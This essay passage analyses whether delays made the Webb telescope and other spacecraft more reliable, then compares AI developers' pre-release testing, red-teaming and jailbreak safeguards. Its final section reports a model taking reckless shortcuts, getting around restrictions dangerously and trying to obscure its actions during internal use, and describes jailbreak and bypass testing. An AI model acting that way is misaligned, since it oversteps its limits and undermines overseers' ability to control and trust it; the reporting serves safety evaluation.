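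About ten years of integration and testing had not revealed these latent faults, and more time on the ground would not necessarily have helped. Pointing involves the whole unfolded observatory, from its gyroscopes to its instruments, and engineers could not test all of that together before launch.

Another fault dated from the start of the design, when the teams responsible for the telescope and the main camera worked from different assumptions about the optics. The telescope team later changed its design to match the camera, which opened a path for starlight to reach the instruments without touching the two largest mirrors. Engineers found the path and blocked most of it, but did not fully analyze it. In orbit, very bright stars in certain positions left faint streaks on some images, so planners now avoid those positions. Menzel and colleagues think that better coordination at the start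 would have avoided the problem.

More time might have helped with a different flaw. Tool marks on mirrors inside one instrument, NIRISS, add faint spikes to its images of stars. After launch, people looked back at the ground-test data and found the same spikes, so they could have caught the flaw before launch without further testing.

Every one of the telescope's instruments has had some anomaly since launch, Trinh, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Evolution of On-Orbit Operations of the Integrated Science Instrument Module*. They count among the most significant a failure on 24 August 2022, when a wheel that selects wavelengths in the mid-infrared instrument, MIRI, did not complete a commanded move. The team changed how it operates MIRI and kept using it. In January 2023 a communications delay interrupted another instrument, NIRISS, which later returned to full operation.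 NASA's *Webb’s NIRISS Returns to Full Operations* (2023) gives a cosmic ray as the likely cause. That April, routine calibration revealed a discrepancy in how much light MIRI was registering at its longest wavelengths, according to NASA's *Mid-Infrared Instrument Operations Update* (2023).

Even so, by 2025 Webb was collecting scientific data more than 80% of the time. *Mise à jour de James Webb, après 4 ans de service* (Adrien, September 2026) reported that MIRI was still gaining new capabilities. STScI's *JWST Call for Proposals for Cycle 6* invites astronomers to apply for a sixth round of observations.

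### Fuel, dust and luck

Webb had to carry propellant for at least 10.5 years, and it has enough for more than 20. It launched with 168 kilograms of fuel and 133 kilograms of oxidizer. The team had budgeted about 70% of this propellant (about 210 kilograms) for the three course corrections on the way to its orbit, but used less than 25% (about 75 kilograms).

Part of the saving came from the rocket's accuracy. Webb had no thrusters on its cold side, where they could have contaminated the mirrors, so it could not push itself back toward the Sun if the rocket sent it too fast. The Ariane therefore gave Webb slightly less speed than it needed, and Webb's thrusters supplied the rest. A less accurate launch would have left more for the thrusters to do. Engineers had also protected the telescope's weight margin for years and used what remained to fill the tanks.

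The launch date also helped, because reaching the orbit took less energy on 25 December than on most other possible days. In that sense the delay did extend the telescope's life, although nobody had chosen the date to save fuel.

Since then, keeping the telescope in orbit has taken about two-thirds of the fuel budgeted for it. Sunlight also pushes on the sunshield and slowly turns the observatory, so its reaction wheels spin faster to resist. Slowing the wheels takes thruster fuel, but planners order the observations so that the pushes largely cancel out, and slowing the wheels has used only 4% of the fuel budgeted for it.

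The telescope has also had bad luck. In May 2022, a tiny meteoroid hit one mirror segment and did more than ten times the damage that engineers had expected that segment to accumulate in six years. Realigning the mirrors corrected part of it, but the telescope's best wave-front error still rose from about 50 to 59 nanometres, against a limit of about 130. The telescope had taken roughly 80 detectable impacts by 2025, but all of them except the May 2022 one had together added only about 2 nanometres of error that realignment could not correct.

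One such hit is not enough to estimate how often they occur, and ten would leave the telescope short of its sharpness requirement. The team now limits the time the mirror spends facing the direction of travel, where collisions are most energetic. Simulations based on the impacts so far suggest that the optics will still meet their requirements after 25 years. Arvai and colleagues attribute the observatory's resilience to its hardware, its surroundings "and admittedly luck".

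The table gives a rough judgment of what the delay contributed to each of these results.

| Result in orbit | Main causes | Part played by the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Complete unfolding | Design, planned tests, repairs | Time for repairs, redesigned parts and extra inspection |
| Recovery on New Year's Eve | Rehearsals, models, available experts | Some of the preparation |
| Sharp, steady images | Mirrors finished by 2011, generous margins | Small |
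| Working near-infrared detectors | Replacement of the decaying originals | Large, from the delay of 2011 |
| Fuel for more than 20 years | Accurate launch, full tanks, good date | Accidental |
| Little damage from meteoroids | Surroundings, luck, careful pointing | None |

### 344 things that had to work

The delay could have mattered most during the unfolding, because that stage involved 295 of the telescope's 344 single points of failure. The table shows the chance that all 344 work if their failures are independent.

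| Reliability of each item | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 99% | 3% |
| 99.9% | 71% |
| 99.99% | 97% |
| 99.997% | 99% |

For a 99% chance of overall success, each item can fail only about once in 34,000 tries. Testing alone could not demonstrate this, because engineers would have to operate about 100,000 identical items without a failure to be 95% confident of so low a rate. For comparison, the conservative estimate for Webb's release devices was about one failure in 2,000. Engineers had to gain most of their confidence from understanding how each part could fail and inspecting how workers had assembled it.

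The calculation is a simplification, partly because the telescope could still be useful after some single-point failures. Under Goddard's rules, an item is a single-point failure if losing it would stop the mission from fully meeting its top-level requirements. For example, 15 of the 49 items that remain after the unfolding belong to the instruments, and losing one would reduce the science without ending the mission. Controllers could also sometimes have rescued a step that failed at first.

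The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. Most of Webb's release devices were versions of one basic design, so a single flaw could have affected many of them. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that gives each of the 344 items a 10% chance of failing, and that no item fails without the flaw. Each item still works 99.9% of the time on average, but the chance that all of them work is 99%, compared with 71% if they fail independently. The chance is higher because failures occur only in the 1% of cases where the flaw is present.

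Shared flaws can make backups less useful. If each side of a release device fails once in 100 tries and the two sides are independent, both fail together only once in 10,000. But the device may fail once in 100 if the same flaw disables both sides. This was the concern in 2019, when one side of a device failed in a test. The investigation revealed many previously unknown ways for these devices to fail, most of them during final assembly and installation. For the four large devices that held the telescope half down during launch, engineers replaced hand winding with more consistent machine methods.

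A list of parts also leaves out bad interactions between parts that each work properly. Such interactions caused the stoppages of December 2022. These did little lasting harm because controllers could restart the observatory, but a similar problem during the unfolding might have been much worse.

### What one success can settle

If one person gave Webb a 95% chance of success before launch and another gave it 70%, the success favours the first view by a factor of 0.95 divided by 0.70, or about 1.36. Someone who had considered the two views equally likely should now raise the probability of the first from 50% to about 58%, a small change for an event that many people took as vindication.

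A failure would have been much more informative. It would have favoured the 70% estimate by 0.30 to 0.05, or six to one, and the same person's confidence in the 95% estimate would have fallen to about 14%. NASA would have to launch six identical telescopes, all successfully, to get comparably strong evidence for the 95% estimate.

Counting the unfolding as 295 successes instead of one adds no evidence under the simple model. With 295 successes and no failures, one can be 95% confident that each item is at least 99% reliable. But 295 items that are each 99% reliable have only a 5% chance of all working, and the telescope's single success is already enough for 95% confidence that its chance of working was at least 5%.

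Measurements from orbit are more informative than success alone, because they show how close the telescope came to its limits. The low jitter and accurately predicted temperatures are good evidence that the models and margins worked. They are much weaker evidence about rare assembly errors, such as a badly wound release device, because a device that barely opened may look the same afterwards as one that opened easily.

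Even many more successes would not show how much the delay improved Webb's reliability. Suppose one person believes the delay raised its reliability from 70% to 95%, and another believes its reliability would have been 95% anyway. Both give the telescope that flew a 95% chance of working, so its success is not evidence for one view over the other. Deciding between them requires evidence about the telescope that would have flown without the delay.

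### If Webb had launched in October 2018

The 2011 plan set the launch for October 2018. The table lists the main faults known to have come to light from 2017 onward, and whether each appeared in work the project would have needed to do before any launch.

| Fault | How it came to light | Already in the plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking thruster valves | Leak check, 2017 | Yes |
| Snagging sunshield cable | First unfolding of the flight sunshield, 2017 | Yes |
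| Blanket pulling on the mirror | Houston cold test, 2017, with later modelling and inspection | Yes |
| Loose fasteners on the sunshield covers | Acoustic test, 2018 | Yes |
| Debris in the high-gain antenna | Integration and test, November 2018 | Probably |
| Faulty amplifier and processor | Preparation for a vacuum test, 2019 | Yes |
| Weakness in the release devices' backup | Test during integration, 2019 | Yes |
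| Faulty radio transponders | Integration and test, January 2021 | Unclear |
| Covers that could hit a radiator | Audit after the 2018 review | No |
| Air trapped in the folded sunshield | Concern raised by the project office | Unclear |

A telescope launched with the hardware of early 2017 would have had at least the first four of these faults. The valves could have shortened the mission, and the cable could have ended it. By October 2018 engineers knew about all four faults but had not finished fixing them. NASA also had no complete telescope to launch at either date, because workers did not join its two halves until August 2019.

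In a more realistic alternative, managers would have insisted on the launch date. Planned tests found most of these faults, so NASA could have kept the date only by skipping tests or ignoring their results. A telescope launched that way would very probably have been less reliable than Webb, but this comparison shows the value of the tests and repairs and is little evidence for the value of extra time.

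The best case for the delay comes from comparing the real Webb with a third alternative, in which the builders made fewer mistakes, all the planned tests went well, and the telescope launched in October 2018. It would have had sound valves, tight fasteners and a repaired cable. But there would have been no review board in 2018 and no audit, so the covers might have flown without the bumpers that engineers later added to protect the radiator. The team might also have worried less about trapped air, although someone could have raised that concern on any schedule. They would also have prepared fewer contingency plans and held fewer rehearsals. This Webb would probably have been somewhat less reliable than the real one, but nobody has estimated by how much, and the difference could be small.

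A launch in 2018 might even have avoided some faults. Electronics can degrade with age and use, so the amplifier, the processor or the transponders might still have been working properly then. Repeated folding and unfolding also wore the sunshield.

### Which came first

For most of the faults in the table, verification caused the delay. A test exposed a fault, engineers stopped to repair it, and NASA postponed the launch or used schedule reserve. NASA's willingness to run the tests and act on the results protected the telescope. The same policy could have produced an equally sound telescope years earlier if there had been fewer faults to repair. The fasteners could have stayed loose through just as long a delay if NASA hadn't followed that policy.

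In other cases, a delay with an unrelated cause left time for more assurance work, and people chose to use it. This happened with the decaying detectors and the commissioning reviews of 2020.

People who worked on Webb emphasise different parts of this history. Menzel and colleagues give the late delays some credit for the smooth commissioning. Jonathan Arenberg, an engineer at Northrop Grumman, gives three main lessons in *The Universe's First Selfie*, published in Aerospace America: model the system early, plan its verification from the start, and rehearse until the team can handle surprises. The first two depend on decisions made long before the launch began to slip. The delay helped with the third by giving the team more time to rehearse.

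## Other delayed spacecraft and when waiting removes faults

Other delayed spacecraft offer some further evidence of what a delay contributes. The loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 halted shuttle flights, which delayed the launches of the Hubble Space Telescope and Galileo, a probe bound for Jupiter, by about three and a half years each. The delays were unrelated to the condition of either spacecraft, and each then flew with a serious fault.

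### Hubble's mirror

Hubble was due to launch in October 1986, but the shuttle Discovery did not carry it into orbit until 24 April 1990. Engineers used part of the wait to run more tests and replace a suspect battery. But the main mirror had been the wrong shape since the contractor, Perkin-Elmer, finished polishing it in April 1981. Two months after launch, NASA announced that the telescope could not focus properly. The design called for 70% of a star's light to fall within 0.1 arcseconds of the centre of its image, but in orbit that light spread out to 0.7 arcseconds.

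NASA appointed a board under Lew Allen, the director of JPL, to investigate. Its report, *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), traces the error to the equipment that Perkin-Elmer used to check the mirror. Opticians shape a mirror by reflecting light off it, comparing the result with a template, and polishing wherever the two differ. Hubble's mirror was hard to test because it was not part of a sphere, so the opticians used a null corrector, a set of optics that makes a correctly shaped mirror look spherical. Perkin-Elmer built a new type from two small mirrors and a lens, whose spacing had to be right to within 10 micrometres. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, 130 times the permitted error.

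The records were missing, so the board had to infer how this happened. To set the spacing, an operator was meant to reflect light off the end of a metal rod of known length. A cap with a small hole covered that end, and some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away, so the light probably bounced off the cap instead. The lens then had to move further than its adjusting screws allowed, and workers added spacers. Someone should have asked why the spacers were needed. Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror to match the faulty template almost perfectly.

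Two other instruments had shown the error. One imitated a perfect mirror, and engineers used it to align the main test. It showed the same distortion every time, but they blamed the instrument. The other was a null corrector made only of lenses, which engineers used in 1981 to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. It also showed a distortion, but they dismissed the result because they thought this device was less precise.

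The mirror's error was about 0.4 of a wavelength of light, the unit opticians use for such distortions. The first instrument was accurate to 0.14 of a wavelength and the second to 0.02. Perkin-Elmer wanted an accuracy of 0.01, which it believed only the new null corrector could provide. Its engineers called that device "certified" and the other two "uncertified", although the board found no document certifying it. The other two were easily accurate enough to show that the mirror had the wrong shape, though not to confirm that it met its specification.

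The conflicting data deeply worried some people in the division that made the mirror, but their concerns never left the division. The company's optical designers did not follow how others used their equipment, and managers kept quality inspectors out of key areas. The project was also late, far over budget and under threat of cancellation. Nobody acted on an urgent recommendation for independent tests, and after the polishing, managers dropped the final review of the data and reassigned the team to save money. John Mangus, a member of the board, told the Los Angeles Times (*NASA, Builder to Share Blame in Final Report on Hubble Flaws*) that the flaw came partly from the same management climate as the Challenger disaster, in which engineers were discouraged from raising concerns.

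The years on the ground gave NASA ample time to find the mistake. The null corrector was still at the top of its test tower, essentially as Perkin-Elmer had left it. On 22 July 1990, less than three weeks after the board's appointment, investigators put the alignment instrument back in place and took a new reading. It was nearly identical to one from June 1982 that they found in an employee's notebook. Engineers could have made the same comparison in 1987, but did not because nobody with the authority to order it thought there was anything to look for.

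A repair on the ground would have been possible but expensive. Eastman Kodak had made a backup mirror that almost certainly had the right shape, and had tested it in two ways, but installing it would have meant taking the telescope apart. Instead, astronauts fitted correcting optics in orbit in December 1993.

### Galileo's antenna

Galileo was at its Florida launch site, ready for a May 1986 launch, when the accident happened. It went back to California and launched in October 1989. On 11 April 1991, controllers commanded its main antenna to open like an umbrella. The motors stalled after 56 seconds, with three of the 18 ribs stuck on one side.

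*The Galileo High Gain Antenna Deployment Anomaly* (Johnson, 1994) reconstructs the failure from telemetry and from tests on a spare antenna. Two titanium pins, pressed into metal sockets, held each rib in place for launch. A ceramic coating on the pins anchored a dry lubricant. One socket in each pair was a V-shaped groove, which concentrated the load on small patches of the pin. The pressure there was about five times what the coating could bear, so the pins deformed and the coating broke the first time workers folded the antenna at full load.

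Vibration then rubbed the lubricant away. The antenna crossed the United States by road four times: from its Florida factory to California, to the launch site, back to California after the accident, and to the launch site again. It travelled on its side, so the pins at the top and bottom moved most. Vibration tests at JPL shook the antenna in the same direction and wore the same pins. After launch, the rocket's upper stage shook the bare metal parts against each other in a vacuum, and they seized.

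Galileo's engineers had tested the antenna repeatedly, and it had always opened. Freshly exposed titanium quickly reacts with oxygen in air, which keeps friction low enough for the ribs to come free. Tests on sample materials gave a friction coefficient of no more than 0.35 in air, but more than 1 when the same worn surfaces rubbed in a vacuum. The engineers had also tested the flight antenna in a vacuum chamber, where it opened because nothing had shaken the pins in the vacuum beforehand. To reveal the fault, they would have had to wear the pins in air, shake them in a vacuum and then open the antenna. Johnson concludes that further tests in air would only have worn out the drive system.

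The delay caused two of the four road trips. The others, and at least some of the vibration testing, would have happened anyway, and the pins had been damaged before any of them. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1997) therefore attributes the failure to the design of the mechanism that held the ribs. Spaceflight Now's *The Galileo trials* gives more weight to the last truck journey to Florida, after which nobody checked the lubricant. Both explanations can be right, since the design made the pins vulnerable and the journeys wore them down. Nobody knows whether the antenna would have opened after a 1986 launch, but there is no evidence that storage itself harmed it.

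The problem was easy to fix for anyone who knew about it. Galileo's antenna was based on a type carried by NASA's relay satellites, and all ten of these antennas had opened by the end of 1993. For all but the first pair, workers had fitted freshly lubricated pins shortly before launch and sent the antennas by air. The first pair opened without these precautions, which suggests that their gentler sockets and lower load mattered more. Galileo spent about three years in California while workers modified it for a new route past Venus, so they had plenty of time to change the pins. Engineers later found ways to return data through a much slower antenna and expected to meet 70% of the mission's objectives.

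### InSight's two instruments

The delay of InSight, a NASA lander designed to study the interior of Mars, had a much clearer purpose. The lander's main instrument was a French-built seismometer that could detect ground movements smaller than an atom. The sensors had to sit in a vacuum inside a sealed metal sphere, which leaked during 2015. Engineers repaired it, but a December test in extreme cold revealed another leak, and NASA called off the launch planned for March 2016.

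Earth and Mars are well placed for such a flight only about every 26 months, so the next opportunity was in May 2018. JPL designed a new vacuum enclosure, and the French space agency assembled and tested the instrument. The delay cost about $150 million. InSight landed in November 2018, and its seismometer recorded more than 1,300 marsquakes before the lander ran out of power in December 2022.

This is the best case for delay among the three spacecraft. A test had found a specific fault, NASA accepted the result less than three months before the planned launch, and the engineers knew what they had to fix. The orbits of the planets determined the length of the delay, so the 26 months are weak evidence of how much time the repair needed.

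The same 26-month delay did not prevent the failure of InSight's other main instrument, a German-built probe designed to hammer itself up to 5 metres into the ground and measure the heat coming from below. It stalled just beneath the surface because the soil gave it less grip than its designers had expected. Engineers had tested the probe in artificial soils on Earth, but none had behaved quite like the soil at the landing site.

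### Roman, the telescope that came early

The Nancy Grace Roman Space Telescope is NASA's first large space telescope since Webb. CBS News' *Roman Space Telescope, NASA's next "great observatory," poised for Sunday launch* reports that it launched on 30 August 2026 with a mirror the size of Hubble's, originally made for a spy satellite. Before the launch, NASA's science chief, Nicky Fox, repeatedly described the project as ahead of schedule and under budget.

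That is true of NASA's revised plan, which allowed $4.3 billion and a launch as late as May 2027. NASA set Roman's first cost and schedule baselines in February 2020, according to GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021). NASA Watch's *GAO Report on Roman Space Telescope* reports that NASA revised them in 2021 because of the pandemic, moving the date from October 2026 to May 2027 and raising the cost from $3.9 billion. Roman therefore launched eight or nine months before its revised date but only one or two months before its original one, and it may have cost up to 10% more than first planned. Webb launched 90 months after its first baseline date.

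Roman's managers deliberately avoided Webb's funding problems. In The Space Review's *Flagships on a budget*, deputy project manager Jackie Townsend credits a cost cap set early in development and "forward-phased" funding, which arrived early enough to prevent shortages. In SpacePolicyOnline's *Roman Space Telescope Launching in September*, project manager Jamie Dunn says the team designed the telescope to stay within the cap, and in return NASA headquarters and Congress kept the funding stable. When the contractor L3Harris performed poorly and its contracts became more expensive, the project paid from its reserves. Webb lacked such reserves in 2008 and had to defer work.

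These are the managers' own explanations of their success, and Roman was also an easier telescope to build. Its mirror already existed and was small enough to launch without folding. Engineers could run a thermal vacuum test on the joined spacecraft, telescope and instruments, which was impossible for Webb. They completed that test on 14 October 2025, according to the STScI newsletter, and the operations centre used the results to test its data processing from end to end for the first time. A project that can test the whole machine needs less time to build and check models of it.

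Roman has done well in orbit so far. By 22 October it had passed a comprehensive checkout and begun the last phase of commissioning (NASA, 2026). In November, the team measured and corrected small shifts that the launch had caused in the instruments (Jspace News, *Roman Space Telescope team aligns its instruments*, 2026). NASA scheduled the release of the first images for 7 December (Tingley, *NASA will release the 1st images from the Roman Space Telescope today*, 2026). An error as large as Hubble's would probably have shown up by then, since Hubble's did within two months. Three months is too short a time to reveal much about parts that wear out, but Roman has shown that a large telescope can reach orbit in working order without years of delay.

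### What statistics can add

A handful of cases can show what is possible but not what is typical. A better test would compare the number of failures in orbit across many delayed and undelayed spacecraft. GAO has published yearly assessments of NASA's major projects since 2009, most recently *NASA* (2026), but these measure cost and schedule during development.

The closest well-known study is probably David Bearden's *A complexity-based risk assessment of low-cost planetary missions* (2003). Bearden worked at the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that advises the US government. He scored each spacecraft's complexity using technical features such as its mass, power and instruments, then plotted the scores against development time and cost. Missions that failed or were impaired tended to have had less time and money than others of similar complexity.

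This supports giving a difficult project a long enough schedule. It is weaker evidence for extending the schedule later, because Bearden measured total development time, so a year of planned testing counted the same as a year of waiting for a part. Time and money also tend to rise together, so either could explain the result. The number of failures was also small.

Castet and Saleh (2009), in *Satellite and satellite subsystems reliability*, had far more data, covering 1,584 satellites launched between 1990 and 2008. They found that the risk of failure is highest early in orbit and then falls, as one would expect if some satellites launch with latent faults. But the study did not compare satellites by how thorough their testing was or how late they launched, so it cannot show whether more time would have helped.

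Even a study designed for the purpose would have two problems. The first is sample size. Suppose 10% of punctual spacecraft fail and 5% of delayed ones do. Researchers would need more than 400 spacecraft in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. NASA launches only a few large science missions in a typical year.

The other problem is that projects often run late because the spacecraft is difficult to build or because tests have found faults in it. Delayed spacecraft might therefore fail more often even if every delay made them safer, just as people who have recently seen a doctor are sicker on average than people who have not. The Challenger accident came close to removing this bias because it delayed every shuttle payload regardless of condition, but it affected too few spacecraft for useful statistics.

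### A simple model of latent faults

A small calculation can make the reasoning more precise. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a spacecraft has 20 latent faults, each with a 5% chance of ending the mission, and that these chances are independent. The probability of success is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36%. In every quarter of a year, engineers find and repair a fifth of the faults, but their work also introduces one new fault:

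faults next quarter = 0.8 × faults now + 1

The number of faults falls from 20 to 17, then to 14.6, 12.7 and 11.1. After a year, the chance of success has risen to 56%. But if the tests find nothing and work continues, the same one-year delay raises the number of faults to 24 and lowers the chance of success to 29%.

Removing a fifth of the faults each quarter takes three steps. A test has to reveal a fault, engineers have to believe the result, and they need the means to repair the fault. If tests reveal 40% of the faults, engineers act on 70% of those, and 70% of the repairs succeed, they remove 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20%. If any of these shares is zero, they remove nothing. The fourth condition is careful work, which limits the number of new faults.

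The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Faults after a year | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Launch immediately | 20 | 36% |
| Original assumptions | 11.1 | 56% |
| No test can reveal 5 of the original 20 faults | 14.1 | 49% |
| Engineers dismiss half of the faults they would have repaired | 16.6 | 43% |
| Work adds three faults a quarter instead of one | 17.0 | 42% |
| Tests reveal nothing, or nobody can repair what they reveal | 24 | 29% |

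More time does not help find a fault if the test cannot detect it. With five such faults, the chance of success never rises above about 60%, however long the project continues. Galileo's engineers could have opened the antenna on the ground every month for a decade without learning about the pins. They needed a different test, and to design one they would have needed some idea of how the antenna might fail.

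Whether people believe a test result depends partly on what they agreed beforehand. Allen's board found that Perkin-Elmer's procedures mostly did not specify the expected results of the optical tests, so inexperienced staff could not tell when a reading was unacceptable. The quality inspectors also reported to the manager of the project they were inspecting. The board recommended giving inspectors a separate line to top management and clear authority to stop work. Neither measure takes much time, and both would make a delay more useful.

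Repair depends on being able to reach the hardware. Astronauts could reach Hubble, and InSight's seismometer was still on Earth. Galileo was already on its way to Jupiter, so its controllers could only try to free its antenna remotely. They turned the spacecraft toward and away from the Sun seven times, hoping that heating and cooling would work the pins loose. They also swung a smaller antenna against its stop six times to jolt the structure, and pulsed the motors to produce more force, but nothing they tried freed the ribs.

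Careful work becomes more important as a project goes on. Under the original assumptions, the number of faults settles at five, because engineers then remove one and add one each quarter, and the chance of success levels off at 77%. The second year of delay raises that chance from 56% to 68%, but the third raises it only to 73%. If a spacecraft starts with four faults, a year of delay lowers its chance of success from 81% to 79%. The same unfolding test can therefore be worthwhile early in a project and harmful near the end, as Leitner and Hyde judged it would be for Webb.

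Long delays probably help less than the model predicts, because engineers tend to find the easy faults first. The model also treats all faults as equally dangerous, but removing one severe fault can matter more than removing ten minor ones. InSight's delay, for example, was worthwhile because engineers used it to fix a single leak.

Managers see only the faults their tests reveal, so they do not know how many remain. A run of clean tests can mean either that few faults are left or that the tests cannot detect them. Galileo's antenna, for example, passed its tests on the ground and then failed in space. To tell the two cases apart, engineers can plant known faults in a replica or simulator and count how many their tests catch, or they can check the same property with a second method that works differently. Hubble's builders had made such a second check by accident, and its result was correct.

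## 2023 to 2026: what AI developers have done with extra time

An AI developer can repair its product after launch far more easily than NASA could have repaired Webb, because most language models run in data centres that the developer controls. But extra time still removes faults only if tests reveal them and people act on the results.

Developers make a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, in two main stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers adjust it with example answers and with reinforcement learning, in which a reward function scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Along the way, developers save copies of the model, called snapshots, and test them for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for misaligned behaviour, or acting against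 the intentions of developers or users. If they find the results acceptable, they give the model to their own staff and later to customers.

A delay can happen before any of these steps, or after release if the developer has to withdraw the model. Developers rarely publish a planned release date, so there is usually no baseline like the one GAO used for Webb. Often one can measure only the time between the end of training and release.

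### GPT-4 and a model nobody could recall

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. It said it had spent six months making the model safer. More than 50 outside experts tested the model for dangerous behaviour, and OpenAI used their findings in further training. In its internal tests, the released model was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for forbidden content.

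That figure compares two different models. Measuring what the extra months contributed would require comparing the released GPT-4 with the August 2022 version, and OpenAI published mainly examples for that comparison. The public also got access before the seven months were over, when Microsoft put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023. Some users soon had long conversations in which it produced threats and declarations of love, and Microsoft responded by limiting the length of conversations.

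OpenAI spent much of the time before the official release on verification and the resulting safety training. But it had not announced an earlier date, so outsiders can't tell whether any of that time was a delay.

OpenAI's open-weight model of 2025 is a clearer case. Anyone can download such a model, run it without the developer and train it further, so its release, like a space launch, cannot be undone. In June 2025, chief executive Sam Altman moved the release to later in the summer, citing an unexpected research result. On 11 July he postponed it again to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. OpenAI released the model in two sizes on 5 August.

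OpenAI's researchers had trained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-funded attacker might do after downloading it. It still fell short of the level OpenAI classed as high capability. This was a good test because it imitated misuse the company could not stop after release. The July postponement, of about three and a half weeks, therefore looks like added verification, although OpenAI has not said how much of this work it did after 11 July. The reason OpenAI gave in June was too vague to classify.

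### A 24-hour review

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its use of extra time in more detail. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports the model's tests and risks, as well as some failures of the testing itself. Staff could start using snapshots of earlier models as soon as the tests done during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview was so much more capable that the company worried the model might damage internal systems, so for the first time Anthropic kept a new model out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours while a small group tested it.

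Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) ran about a dozen sets of tests in parallel. They replayed a week of real coding requests from staff, checked whether the model was hiding dangerous abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own parameters. They found no evidence of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Staff began using the model on 24 February 2026.

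The review missed the behaviour that later concerned Anthropic most. Internal use produced a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In some, the model took reckless shortcuts or got around obstacles in dangerous ways, and at times it tried to obscure what it had done. Anthropic changed the training at several points in response, and considers the final version greatly improved but not entirely free of the problem.

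Part of the difficulty was that these incidents were rare. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the model's outputs. Testers would need at least 30,000 independent outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one event that rare. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than 1 in 500,000 outputs, so testers would need at least 1.5 million to have the same chance of seeing it.

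More time would have allowed more samples, but the tests also differed too much from real use. The worst behaviour occurred in long sessions on networked computers, which Anthropic had difficulty imitating in automated tests. Galileo's engineers had a similar problem when they tested an antenna in air, although it would have to open in a vacuum. Anthropic also found that the 24-hour limit encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures.

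Monitored use by staff turned out to be the more informative test. It follows the "test as you fly" rule, but it exposes the company to the faults the test is meant to find. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, with rehearsals beforehand and more tests inside the tools that staff use.

The 24 hours were spent on additional verification. The changes to training that followed corrected faults in the original product, so they were closer to the repair of Webb's snagging cable than to the repair of its damaged transducers. How long those changes took is not public.

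### Nine weeks to a public version

On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability that would help attackers as much as defenders. Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the company wanted to give the software industry time to prepare.

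Anthropic also hoped to offer models of this class to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards. It released one, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

Fable 5 was a newer model, roughly as capable as Mythos Preview or somewhat more so, at less than half the price. Anthropic has not said whether the model or its safeguards were ready first, so it may have spent some of the nine weeks finishing a cheaper product that it would have built anyway.

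The most important of the new safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model produces. When they detect a request related to hacking, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the month before launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on safeguards against hacking, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

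Testers looked especially for a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement that outsiders competing for rewards had found none in more than 1,000 hours. One outside partner sent harmful hacking requests, both plainly and with 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first test. In a further evaluation, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks, but nobody tried to evade them.

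These results are good evidence that the safeguards made the public release much safer than it would have been without them. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out universal jailbreaks. It wants them to take so much time and effort that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

Anthropic also saved time by making the model less useful, much as an engineer who has no time to measure a load precisely can make the part thicker. To release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, it tuned the classifiers so broadly that they also caught many harmless requests, and it sent most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model. The safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

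Most of the documented work on safeguards therefore added verification or margin, whereas only a small part of Webb's delay went to either.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Three days after the launch, Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that demonstrated an attack. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals inside or outside the country from using the model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, calls the ban an escalation in the use of export controls. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

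Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic argues that the bypass was minor. In its tests, several less capable models could find the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. The company benefits from this conclusion, but it names the models, so others can check the claim. It also says researchers at the US government's AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

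A successful test can be narrow. The 1,000 hours of testing that found no universal jailbreak gave little assurance against a minor bypass that unlocked only one kind of request.

The new classifier added some margin, but Anthropic has not said how long it took to build, and the government decided when the suspension ended. Waiting for permission does not fit any of the four uses of Webb's lost time. Waiting for computing capacity is closer to waiting for money, and it does not make a model safer. At launch, for example, Anthropic planned to drop Fable 5 from its standard subscriptions after two weeks and restore it when it had enough capacity.

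### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

Project Glasswing was also meant to help defenders repair widely used software before attackers had a comparable model. Much of that software is open source, and its maintainers are often volunteers.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The table shows the totals as of 2 November 2026.

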